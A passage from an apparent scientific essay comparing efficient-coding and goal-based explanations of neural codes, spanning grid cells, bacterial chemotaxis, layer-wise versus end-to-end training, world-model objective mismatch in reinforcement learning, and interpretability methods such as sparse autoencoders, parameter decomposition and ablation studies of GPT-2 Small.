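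They also point out that the input to an eye depends on the body that carries it. Some ganglion cells in mice and rabbits respond best to movement in a particular direction at a particular speed. The best speed across the retina differs between the two species, but it corresponds to about the same speed across the visual field because a rabbit's eye is larger. This weakens Brette's argument from species that share surroundings but differ in colour vision. Animals with different eyes, heights and movements can receive different inputs from the same field, so some differences between species may reflect their inputs rather than their goals.

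### A code for keeping track of position

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each cell fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. A rodent's grid cells fall into a handful of groups called modules. All the cells in a module have the same lattice, but shifted by different amounts.

*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews two decades of attempts to explain this arrangement. Some theories treat it as the most efficient code for position, without considering how the animal uses the code. The most natural versions of these theories predict place cells, which animals also have and which usually fire in a single place, rather than grid cells. Theorists have found ways to get hexagonal lattices from an efficient code, but these lattices fall into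 two groups rotated 30 degrees relative to each other, whereas experiments show that all the lattices in a real module line up.

A module is an inefficient design. If one of its cells cannot distinguish two places because both lie on its lattice, no other cell in the module can either. Together, the cells would carry more information if their lattices were rotated or stretched relative to one another.

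The design makes sense if the animal has to work out where it is from its own movements, which is called path integration. For example, in a corridor with 12 places, a brain with seven cells could divide the cells into a module of three and a module of four, with one cell active in each. The modules repeat every three and every four places, so their combined state is different at each of the 12 places. When the animal steps to the right, each module just activates its next cell. This works everywhere in the corridor, even where the animal has never been.

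Seven cells that can each be on or off have 128 possible patterns, so a code that used all of them could distinguish more than ten times as many places. But the brain would then need to learn separately which pattern follows which at every place. The code it uses instead has much less capacity but is easy to update.

Experiments support this explanation. In one that Dorrell and Whittington describe, researchers removed a type of glutamate receptor from the relevant brain areas. This disrupted the grid cells but not other cells that respond to place, and the animals became worse at path integration. Models that combine path integration with an efficient code for position produce lattices that line up. To produce several modules, the models also need a measure of quality that doesn't increase when places that are already easy to tell apart are separated further.

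For grid cells, then, efficiency with respect to the input alone predicts the wrong code, and adding a requirement from the rest of the system corrects the prediction. Efficiency is still part of the explanation, because the successful models also limit how much the neurons can fire. Some grid cells also respond to the direction the animal is heading, and these cells seem to update the animal's position in a way that no model deriving grid cells from an objective has reproduced. In some artificial networks trained on path integration, another kind of cell does the updating, and the network can do the task without its grid cells. The same objective can therefore produce similar cells that have different functions.

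### Any code is best for something

Theorists who worked on grid cells knew what they had to explain before they chose an objective. This is common in studies of neural codes, and it makes success easier to achieve than it looks. The rule for spacing a sensor's levels shows how serious the problem can be. Someone who has measured how densely the levels are spaced, $\lambda(s)$, and how common each input is, $p(s)$, but does not know what errors cost, $w(s)$, can always choose

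$$w(s)=\frac{\lambda(s)^3}{p(s)}$$

and the measured code will turn out to be optimal. In the fly's eye, where $\lambda$ is roughly equal to $p$, the costs would have to be proportional to $p(s)^2$. A fly for which errors mattered most at the commonest contrasts would therefore need the same response curve for its goal as for efficiency. It is hard to say whether real flies are like that, because nobody can read $w$ off the cell.

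Which code does well also depends on the environment researchers choose to simulate. In *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017) simulated bacteria they call speculators, which compare the present food concentration with its long-term average. A speculator keeps tumbling if the concentration is above average and swims away if it is below. This strategy is nearly the opposite of *E. coli*'s, but it did as well where food was unevenly spread and changed slowly. It also resembles the behavior of a real bacterium, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, when it grows with oxygen.

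The best response can also depend on other features of the cell. In the simulations of *Evolution of response dynamics underlying bacterial chemotaxis*, a cell's score was the average concentration it met over a fixed time. Cells that could respond only weakly did best by swimming until they met a high concentration and then tumbling for a long time. Cells with a strong response did best by adapting, as *E. coli* does, and those in between did best with a mixture of the two. The choice of environment and cell sensitivity therefore largely determines which response does best.

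A model can predict a system's responses correctly and still be wrong about its parts. Virgili and Marre give an example from the retina. When a regular series of flashes stops, some ganglion cells respond to the missing flash. A deep neural network trained to predict ganglion cells' responses reproduced this effect. From the network's workings, researchers guessed that the response arises where signals from several kinds of bipolar cell, an earlier stage in the retina, combine. Later work found that the key component was instead an amacrine cell whose inhibitory connections weaken with repeated use.

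A more demanding test has to fix the rival predictions in advance and then change something they disagree about. For a sensory neuron, the experimenter could keep each stimulus as common as before and change only which mistakes have serious consequences. The efficient code should stay the same, while the goal-directed code should become finer where mistakes now have worse consequences. Changing how common the stimuli are would usually shift both codes, so the result would be much less useful for telling them apart.

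The same approach could work for *E. coli*. Mattingly and colleagues note that laboratory strains have long been selected for spreading as a group, in which the cells follow a steep gradient that moves with them. Biologists could let one population evolve under those conditions and another in small, stationary patches of food. By the calculation above, the moving gradient should favour a weaker negative lobe and the stationary patches a stronger one. If both populations kept the same response, that would count against the idea that the response is a compromise between climbing and gathering, unless the necessary mutations had not arisen.

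## Networks whose parts are trained on objectives of their own

Engineers choose the objective that shapes a part of an artificial neural network, so they know what that objective is. They can also train the network again with a different objective and compare the results.

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum and passes the new list to the next layer. The first layer might take in the brightness of each point in a photograph, and the last might give the probability that the photograph shows a cat. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is. Training runs through many examples and repeatedly shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In end-to-end training, a single loss at the output determines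 the change to every weight.

A network with only two weights shows what this means for a part. A sensor turns an input $x$ into a signal $h=ax$, and a responder turns the signal into an output $\hat y=bh$. If the right output is $y$ and the loss is $L=\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2$, the chain rule gives the effect on the loss of a small change in the sensor's weight:

$$\frac{dL}{da}=\frac{dL}{d\hat y}\cdot\frac{d\hat y}{dh}\cdot\frac{dh}{da}=(\hat y-y)\cdot b\cdot x.$$

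Training corrects the sensor only according to its effect on the whole network's loss, so the sensor has no separate score. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both 1, $a$ starts at 0.5 and $b$ is fixed. If $b=1$, the output is too low, and training raises $a$ to 1. If $b=-1$, the same rule lowers $a$ to −1. A *Paramecium* membrane that learned this way would end up with the right code whether spikes triggered turns or prevented them.

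If training adjusts both weights, any pair with $ab=1$ performs perfectly. If both weights start at 0.5, they rise to 1, and if both start at −0.5, they fall to −1. The two resulting networks perform equally well, even though their sensors' weights have opposite signs.

An engineer could instead give the sensor a local objective. For example, training could adjust the sensor to reduce the error of a temporary decoder that reconstructs $x$ from $h$. Neither $b$ nor $y$ appears in that error. The sensor then has its own standard, which may or may not suit the rest of the network.

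### Layers trained one at a time

In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) split a 32-layer image classifier into modules and trained each one separately, with a small classifier attached to its output. The images were small photographs in ten categories.

| Separately trained modules | Errors on new images |
|---|---|
| 1 (end-to-end) | 7.37% |
| 2 | 10.30% |
| 4 | 16.07% |
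| 8 | 21.19% |
| 16 | 24.59% |

Each module was trained on the same task as the whole network, naming the category, but the whole network performed worse than one trained end to end. The early modules named categories better than the early layers of the end-to-end network, but they did so by discarding information that later modules could have used.

Suppose, for example, that the right answer depends on whether two switches are in the same position, and that a third clue agrees with the right answer six times in ten. The first module can pass on only two of the three clues, and its attached classifier can only add up the evidence from each. Neither switch alone helps that classifier, so the module keeps the third clue and drops at least one switch. A later module could compare the switches, but it never gets both, so the network is right 60 per cent of the time instead of always. *Go beyond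 End-to-End Training* (2023) identifies this irreversible loss of information as the bottleneck of separate training.

Wang and colleagues addressed this by rewarding each module for preserving information about its input as well as for naming the category. They measured preservation by how well a decoder could reconstruct the image from the module's signals. Separately trained modules then came close to end-to-end accuracy with at most 40 per cent of the memory that end-to-end training needs. This supports efficient coding. When an early module has no information about what later modules need, preserving information about its input can be a better objective than a short-sighted version of the network's goal.

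Reconstruction is a reliable guide only if the module has enough room. In the example, any two of the three clues carry 2 bits, so reconstruction does not favor keeping the switches. A module with room for all three clues would lose nothing that later modules might need.

Recent results fit this. In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) trained identical networks of four or eight layers both layer-wise and end-to-end, at different widths. Width is the number of signals each layer can send. They used a self-supervised loss, which needs no category labels. The loss falls when the network's signals for two altered copies of the same photograph agree and when different signals do not duplicate one another. Mansur and Zylberberg then classified new images by finding the labelled images with the most similar signals.

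End-to-end training did clearly better in narrow networks. In four-layer networks 32 times the standard width, layer-by-layer training did better in all three runs. In the plotted run, it peaked at 78.29 per cent correct, while end-to-end training peaked at 77.43 per cent and then fell to 75.39. In eight-layer networks, layer-by-layer training came close to end-to-end training's peak accuracy but never exceeded it. With a different self-supervised loss, end-to-end training kept a small lead even at the greatest width.

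In the widest four-layer networks, end-to-end training reached the lower loss but classified images less accurately. Neither method trained on classification, so this reversal doesn't mean that a layer's own objective worked better than the network's goal. The loss that end-to-end training minimized was only a stand-in for the task. A whole network, like a part, can therefore do better on its training objective and worse at the task it is needed for.

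### Models that predict and planners that act

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Some agents contain a world model, a part that predicts what will follow from each action, and a planner that uses the predictions to choose. Engineers usually train the world model for accuracy but judge the agent by its rewards. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named the problem this creates. If $s$ is the present state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward, the two objectives are

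$$\text{model: }\max_\theta\sum_i\log p_\theta(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i),\qquad\text{planner: }\max_{a_t,a_{t+1},\ldots}\ \mathbb E_\theta\sum_t r(s_t,a_t).$$

The reward does not appear in the first, just as the organism's goal did not appear in the definition of the efficient code.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for a simulated running animal. The models' accuracy over the full range of situations had no clear relation to reward. They also searched for small changes to the last layer of a good pole-balancing model that would make the agent fail. The changes they found reduced the reward from 176 to 98 but made the model's predictions slightly more accurate by the usual measure. They say a globally accurate model would be enough if the training data were practically unlimited and covered every state and action, but an agent meant to learn from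 little experience rarely has such data.

*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) gives one reason for the mismatch. Training checks a model's prediction for the recorded action, whereas planning compares predictions for several possible actions. Suppose turning left would gain an agent 10 points and turning right 11. A model that predicts 15 and 16 is wrong by 5 each time but picks the better action, while a model that predicts 11 and 10 is wrong by only 1 each time but picks the worse one. The evidence that more varied actions in the training data would fix this is incomplete. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports that varied actions reduced errors on recorded data in three tasks without detectably improving what the agents achieved.

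Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how much it matters where a model's errors fall. Their agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Twelve numbers described each state, six of which were irrelevant to the task. A model that erred on the irrelevant numbers succeeded 97 per cent of the time, while one that erred mostly on the relevant numbers succeeded 37 per cent of the time, although their total errors were within 1 per cent of each other. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers. In a second task, one of the previously irrelevant numbers determined which goal was safe, and the models' ranking could reverse. The planner used only the relevant numbers, so errors elsewhere could not have hurt it, but the result is useful for showing how poorly total error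 predicts success in such a case.

In world models learned from images, the link between better prediction and better planning is less clear. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) trained a released model for five more passes through its data. In a block-pushing task, the first pass cut the prediction error by 32 per cent and raised success from 90 to 94.4 per cent. The next four passes cut the error by another 11 per cent, but success hardly changed. Over the fifteen models they saved from the first pass onwards, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Success still had room to improve, since it had started at only 80 per cent where training data were sparse. However, their tests could not detect changes smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, so they may have missed a modest benefit.

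The mismatch also appears in agents built on language models. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes agents that received extra training in predicting the next observation in text-based environments. Some were trained on the true next observation and others on a mismatched one. Training on mismatched observations lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3 to 61.6 per cent, but first-attempt success rates differed by only 0.51 to 2.75 percentage points between the two groups. The effect of the extra training on these agents' success therefore depended little on accurate predictions.

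One response is to train the model for the agent's goal too. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) proposes training the world model and the policy, the rule by which the agent acts, on a single objective. Improving either one raises a guaranteed minimum for the expected reward. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) classifies the many other remedies.

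### A simulated bacterium that learns to climb

An agent's goal can affect what it encounters, and its world model learns from those encounters, so the goal can shape the model even if it is not part of the model's objective. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley studied this in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (2020), using a simulation loosely based on *E. coli*. At each step, the agent detects whether it is facing up or down a chemical gradient, then either runs or tumbles. Its model consists of the probabilities that each action will leave it facing up or down, given its current direction.

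Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning. One sought rising concentrations, one sought information about the model, one was random, and one combined the first two by choosing actions according to

$$\text{expected information about the model}+\mathbb E[\ln P(o)],$$

where $P(o)$ is higher for observations $o$ that the agent prefers. They trained 300 models for each strategy and each length of training, and measured accuracy by comparison with a model that had unlimited data on every action in every state. For the test, they placed each agent 400 units from the source and had all of them choose actions by the combined rule, so that only the models differed.

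| What the agent sought while learning | Accuracy of its model | Models that could not climb after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rising concentration | Lowest | 36% |
| Information | Highest | None |
| Nothing (random actions) | Highest | None |
| Both concentration and information | In between | None |

Agents using the combined strategy learned to climb in the fewest steps and consistently finished close to the source, even though their models were significantly less accurate than those learned from random action. These agents spent most of their time running up the gradient, so they learned a lot about running up it and less about everything else. When the researchers reversed the agents' preference, the models became specialised in running down the gradient.

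The agents that sought only rising concentrations show the danger of too narrow a goal. One agent's model wrongly predicted that tumbling was more likely than running to keep it facing up the gradient. The agent therefore tumbled constantly and never got the evidence that would have corrected the error.

This is weaker evidence for inaccurate models than it first seems. All four models learned by the same rule, and only their data differed. The accurate models also supported climbing, so the benefit of specialisation was faster learning. Tschantz and colleagues go further, saying that their models support adaptive behaviour *because* the models are inaccurate. Part of their reason is that they treat the agent's preference for rising concentrations as a false expectation about the world. Most people would call that preference a goal and wouldn't count it against the model's accuracy.

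The same loop affects current agents. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares two world models for an agent that learns in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment. As training continued, a fixed model's share of exact predictions on the states its agent visited fell from 81 to 68 per cent, while a model that kept learning alongside its agent stayed at 84 to 86 per cent. A part that was accurate early in training can become inaccurate just because the agent visits different states as it improves.

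### Why engineers still train parts to predict

A local objective can supply far more to learn from than the goal does. In the key-and-door task, the agent gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, which takes at least 11 steps. An agent that acts at random might go a long time without a reward, but after every step it can compare its prediction with all twelve numbers that describe the next state.

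Prediction also seems to help most while a model is still poor. The first pass in Cheung and He's experiment improved both prediction and planning. The original model was worse at both where data were sparse. After that stage, the benefit depends on how the rest of the system uses the predictions. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) reports that its image predictions helped most clearly in estimating how well seven policies would score, which requires the model to preserve differences between policies.

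A part trained without reference to a task can also serve several tasks. Mansur and Zylberberg's networks learned without labels, but their signals were good enough to sort photographs into ten categories with more than 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis, argues that a world model fitted closely to one task is often good enough for that task but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes. This is the many-goals argument applied to a part that an engineer wants to reuse.

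These advantages complicate a claim that Santoro, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind made in reply to Brette. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), they argued that progress in AI had come more from studying control, optimisation and learning than from studying codes. Their main example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its designers specified its goal, how it plans and how it learns, and did not need a theory of its internal codes. Researchers can analyse such codes afterwards, as they have with the grid-like cells that appear in some trained networks, but Santoro and colleagues regard the codes as products of training.

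They also thought coding was "logically insufficient" as a framework for designing intelligent agents. An agent's decisions determine what it observes next, so it has no fixed set of inputs to encode. Brette welcomed this as support for his own view.

Much of today's AI instead starts with a large network that engineers train to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, or to produce consistent signals for altered images, and then adapt to particular tasks. In that first stage, the inputs are a fixed set, and the network's actions have no effect on them. Cheung and He note that some engineers freeze a pretrained image encoder and train a world model on top of it. These engineers rely on the encoder's code to be useful for purposes its training did not include. AlphaGo itself began with a network trained to predict the moves of human experts.

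Santoro and colleagues were still right that engineers don't write the codes by hand. They choose an objective, and optimisation finds the code. But the study of codes has contributed to AI by influencing which objectives engineers choose. The main loss in Mansur and Zylberberg's study is called Barlow Twins, after Horace Barlow, the neuroscientist who proposed efficient coding. Its penalty for duplicated signals comes from his idea that a good code avoids redundancy. The argument about agents and their surroundings applies more strongly once a pretrained network begins to act.

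### Training the same network both ways

For a given kind of network, an experiment could measure how much a part's own objective hurts the performance of the whole. Researchers would train one architecture on one task in three ways. In the first, the early layers would learn only to predict or reconstruct, and would stay fixed while the later layers learned the task. In the second, every layer would learn the task end-to-end from the start. In the third, the early layers would learn to predict first and then continue end-to-end. All three would need the same data and the same amount of training, because extra training can improve a network as much as a new objective does. Cheung and He added an objective they had devised to a world model and its predictions improved greatly, but five more passes of ordinary training improved them just as much.

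The researchers would then compare the networks' success at the task and the codes in their early layers. To compare the codes, they would do better to test which inputs each network's early layers can still distinguish. Comparing single units would mislead, since two networks can do the same job with opposite signals, as the network with two weights did. Finally, the researchers would change the task but keep the inputs the same, and repeat everything at several layer widths, because a wide layer can pass on so much information that a poor objective does no harm.

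If Brette is right about codes, the early layers trained end-to-end should change with the task. In narrow networks, these layers should outperform the fixed layers, and the third group's early layers should move away from the code they first learned. If the codes stayed the same when the task changed, or if the fixed layers did as well even in narrow networks, the mismatch would be unimportant for networks of that kind.

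Mansur and Zylberberg have done part of this. Besides accuracy, they measured how evenly the differences between categories were spread across a network's signals, and how large those differences were relative to the variation within a category. In the widest networks, layer-by-layer training scored higher on both measures than end-to-end training, whose scores peaked early in training and then declined. They did not compare these networks with the same ones trained end-to-end on classification itself.

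## What can be concluded about a component inside a trained network

To compare the codes of two trained networks, a researcher has to find out what information about the input their layers contain. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a part's activity. If the probe does better than guessing, the activity contains information about that property, but the rest of the network may not use it.

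The one-bit swimmer shows how different the two questions are. When a turn carries a penalty of 0.5, the best sensor for the cell spikes only if the change in concentration is below −0.5. Suppose an observer must judge from this signal alone whether the concentration fell. A spike, which occurs in a quarter of steps, always means a fall. Without a spike, a rise is twice as likely as a fall, so answering "it rose" is right two times in three. Over all steps the observer is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing, and might conclude that the cell has a rather poor detector of falls, even though the same signal shows without error when a turn is worth the penalty.

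The probe would also mislead someone who used it to choose a sensor. The efficient sensor spikes at every fall, so the observer would always be right, but a cell with that sensor gains nothing. Cutting the link between the sensor and the rest of the cell would leave both scores unchanged, because in this model the cell's actions do not affect the changes it meets.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four things people may mean when they say a layer or a brain area "represents" something: its activity carries information, the information is relevant to the system's goals, the information is in a format that later parts could use, or later parts actually use it. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain useful information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes a lot more processing. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls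 in a usable format even though the texture has nothing to do with where the food is. Many probes are linear, meaning they only add up weighted signals. A later layer could easily do the same, so a linear probe tests whether the information is present and in a usable format, but not whether later layers use it.

An engineer can use a probe that reliably detects some condition from a network's activity as an alarm, even if the network doesn't use that information. But the probe is not evidence of what the probed part does for the network.

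### Two ways to train a sparse autoencoder

A probe can only find what the researcher thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to specify this in advance. It expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, each a pattern of activity across the layer. Researchers hope to recognise what each feature responds to. Single neurons are often harder to interpret, apparently because networks represent more features than they have neurons.

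If $a$ is the layer's activity, the autoencoder computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wa+b),\qquad \hat a=D^{\mathsf T}f+d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $f$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat a$ is the rewritten activity. Researchers usually train it to minimise

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\phi\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the error in the rewritten activity. The second penalises active features, so most features stay at zero. The formula does not depend on what later layers do with the activity.

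Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the first term. They put $\hat a$ into the network in place of $a$, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting output probabilities $\hat y$ with the original ones, $y$. The autoencoder then minimised

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,y)+\phi\sum_i f_i,$$

where the KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. The network's own weights stayed fixed. They tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The table compares three autoencoders for the same layer, each of which raised the model's prediction error by a similar amount from its usual 3.139.

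| What the autoencoder learned to preserve | Features active at a time | Features in use overall | Rise in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activity | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The network's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and the activity of later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The first autoencoder needs more than twice as many active features as the second to keep the network's predictions about equally good, which means that much of what it describes has little effect on the output. To see how this can happen, suppose a layer carries two signals. One varies between −10 and 10, but no later part of the network uses it. The other varies between −1 and 1 and determines the output. An autoencoder with room for one feature would keep the first signal if it had to preserve the layer's activity, and the second if it had to preserve the output. This is the same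 mismatch as in the swimmer's sensor, except that it is in the researchers' description of the network rather than in the network's own code.

An autoencoder trained on the output can mislead in a different way. Suppose later layers add two signals together, and in the original network the first carries the message while the second is always zero. An autoencoder that moved the message to the second signal would leave the output unchanged but no longer describe the original network. Braun and colleagues found signs of something like this. The second autoencoder changed the activity of later layers much more than the first did, and retraining it from a different random start produced quite different features. Their remedy, the third autoencoder, kept most of the reduction in features, changed later layers about as much as the first did, and learned similar features from one training run to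 the next.

The autoencoder has to preserve the network's output, including its mistakes. That is appropriate for a tool meant to explain what the network does, but it means that a feature can matter to the output without helping the network do its task well.

### From features to circuits and weights

Later tools describe how features affect one another. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a network block's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs activity from itself. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares transcoders and autoencoders that differed only in this objective, using an image generator. In all six settings, the transcoders were about as accurate as the autoencoders, or modestly more accurate, for a given number of active features.

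Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the nodes of such a graph as the pieces of the input, the active features and the possible outputs. The strength of each link is the activity of the earlier node multiplied by a weight for its effect on the later one. Each graph applies to a single prompt and depends on a simplified stand-in for the network, which holds some of the network's workings fixed. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the stand-in holds attention fixed, the process that determines which earlier words affect the current one.

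An attribution graph built from small changes can badly underestimate a part's importance. Suppose a network divides its attention between two words with scores of 10 and 0. The first word gets 99.995 per cent of the attention, and a slight change in its score would make almost no difference. Extrapolating from that slight change suggests that removing the whole score of 10 would reduce the word's share by about 0.05 percentage points. Removing it would actually make the scores equal and reduce the share by 50 points. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and also point out that nobody can calculate a network's output from an attribution graph alone. The graph shows how strongly one node influenced another on one occasion, but not the rule that connects them.

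They work with a network's weights instead of its activity. The method builds on Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, who write each matrix of weights as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each piece measures how much of one pattern, $v_c$, its input contains and adds a proportional amount of another pattern, $u_c$, to the output. A piece is causally important for a given input if removing it would change the network's output. A second network learns to predict which pieces are important, and training tests these predictions by removing random amounts of the pieces predicted to be unimportant. The method recovered the right pieces in small artificial networks whose workings the researchers already knew.

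The checks have to include many combinations of removals. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removed them together would count both as unimportant, though the network uses both. The 2026 version therefore also searches for the combinations that do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model with 67 million weights and found 9,972 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were important at each position in the text.

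These pieces do not yet explain the whole model. With only the important ones active, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12 per cent of its original training. A search for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps. After 320 steps the divergence was 40, which means the output was completely different. The pieces gave a better trade-off between simplicity and accuracy than transcoders when each method used its standard objective, but not when both used the same one.

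The results also cast doubt on what counts as a part. Language models contain attention heads, which carry information forward from selected earlier positions in a text. Researchers often treat each head as a unit, and many models have a "previous token head", which mostly attends to the word or part of a word just before the current one. The model Bushnaq and colleagues studied has such a head, but they traced its behaviour to an interaction between two pieces spread over several heads. They removed pieces from one of the layer's matrices, and only one removal greatly reduced attention to recent positions.

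*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without assuming that only one level is real, and the most useful level depends on what they want to explain or control. Williams and colleagues apply this reasoning to feature splitting, the tendency of larger dictionaries to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones. In their view, splitting is a failure only if there was one true list of features to find.

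That argument is convincing for levels, but less convincing for a list that grows because the researcher chose a larger dictionary. Something about the network or the researcher's question should justify the finer division. The weight-based method seems to do better here, since the number of pieces in use stayed about the same when Bushnaq and colleagues gave it room for eight times as many.

### Removing and replacing signals

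The most direct test of what a part contributes is ablation, which replaces the part's signal with something uninformative. Even for the one-bit swimmer, the result depends on what replaces the signal. The swimmer gains 0.0625 per step with its best sensor.

| What replaces the sensor's signal | Gain per step | Apparent value of the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Constant silence | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Spikes at random in a quarter of steps | −0.125 | 0.1875 |
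| Constant spikes | −0.5 | 0.5625 |

The sensor does the same job in every row, but it looks nine times as valuable in the last row as in the first. Its apparent value also depends on the inputs. In calm water, where every change lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the sensor would never spike, so silencing it would have no effect.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the system on two inputs, copies a part's activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the behaviour changes. If the swimmer meets a slight rise and the researcher copies in the signal from a steep fall, the swimmer turns. If the signal comes from a slight fall, the swimmer keeps going, because the sensor is silent for both slight rises and slight falls. The second test corrects the impression from the probe that the sensor's job is to report falls. A researcher who compared only steep falls with steep rises would have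 missed this.

In larger networks, other parts may take over when one is missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known case in GPT-2 Small. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model scores "Mary" above "John" as the next word. Three attention heads help copy the right name to the output. Removing all three changes the gap between the two scores, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

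Ablation tests whether the whole system can do without a part. On Cummins's definition, a part can have a function even if another could take over, as the right kidney can for the left. So the first result alone does not show that the three heads hardly matter.

The backup heads are harder to find, since removing them from the intact model may change almost nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a part's activity and effects in the intact network can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Their method first removes the three main heads, then measures how much more damage each further removal does than it would in the intact model. It ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads whose loss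 did similar damage, the backups no longer stood out. This suggests that the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports such compensation for single heads across a million pieces of ordinary text and in models of different sizes and families, although the repair is usually incomplete.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

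A computer chip is a good test of these methods because engineers already know how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard techniques from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, while it started up three video games. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game when removed, so a researcher might have wrongly concluded that a transistor's function was to run Donkey Kong.

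The chip has no transistors dedicated to a single game. Its transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two binary digits, and any program may use them. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs during start-up, of the three games tested, could easily be essential to a fourth.

In Cummins's terms, the experiment shows that a capacity of the whole, starting Donkey Kong, depends on the transistor, but it doesn't show what the transistor does. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" attributes the whole's capacity to the part. Someone who removed an attention head, saw the model fail at arithmetic and called the head an "arithmetic head" would be making the same mistake.

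Jonas and Kording also ran the equivalent of a probe. They recorded how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the last point on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to brightness, yet none of the five they show has a direct role in setting it. Their activity probably varied with brightness because both differed between stages of the game.

They think removals would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum. This is hard to arrange in a brain but easier in a network, where researchers can choose every input. But very narrow inputs have their own risk, as one of the best-studied heads in GPT-2 Small shows.

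### What one attention head is for

Researchers studying narrow tasks, such as choosing between the names Mary and John, had found attention heads that consistently lowered the score of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of them, L10H7, on a broad sample of web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that appearance and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love". The head makes "love" less likely, which leaves more probability for "war". This improves the model's predictions on ordinary text, but worsens them when the repeated word is the right one, as "Mary" is in the naming task.

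Their evidence comes from several directions. The head's weights show that when it attends to a word, that word is among the ten whose scores it lowers most for 85 per cent of the model's vocabulary. Most of its effect on prediction error passes straight to the output and not through later parts. McDougall and colleagues also removed everything the head does except this one operation, and compared the damage with that from removing its whole direct effect on the output. If $D$ is the average KL divergence from the original output, the share of the head's effect that the operation explains is

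$$1-\frac{D_{\text{operation kept}}}{D_{\text{effect removed}}}=76.9\%.$$

This head and a similar one also account for 39 per cent of the compensation in the Mary and John task. When the heads that copy "Mary" are removed, L10H7 has less to suppress, so it lowers the score of "Mary" less. Both heads reduce the damage by doing less of what they usually do, though an engineer who saw only the compensation might call them backups.

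The accounts of function need different evidence before they would let anyone say that the head's function is to suppress repeated words.

| Account | What would make the claim true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Suppression helps explain how the model predicts text | Interventions, and knowledge of what reads the head's signal |
| Selected effect | A selection process kept the head in preference to rivals because it suppressed repeats | A record of how the head and its rivals changed |
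| Organisational | The head helps maintain a network that in turn maintains the head | Signs that the running network renews its parts |
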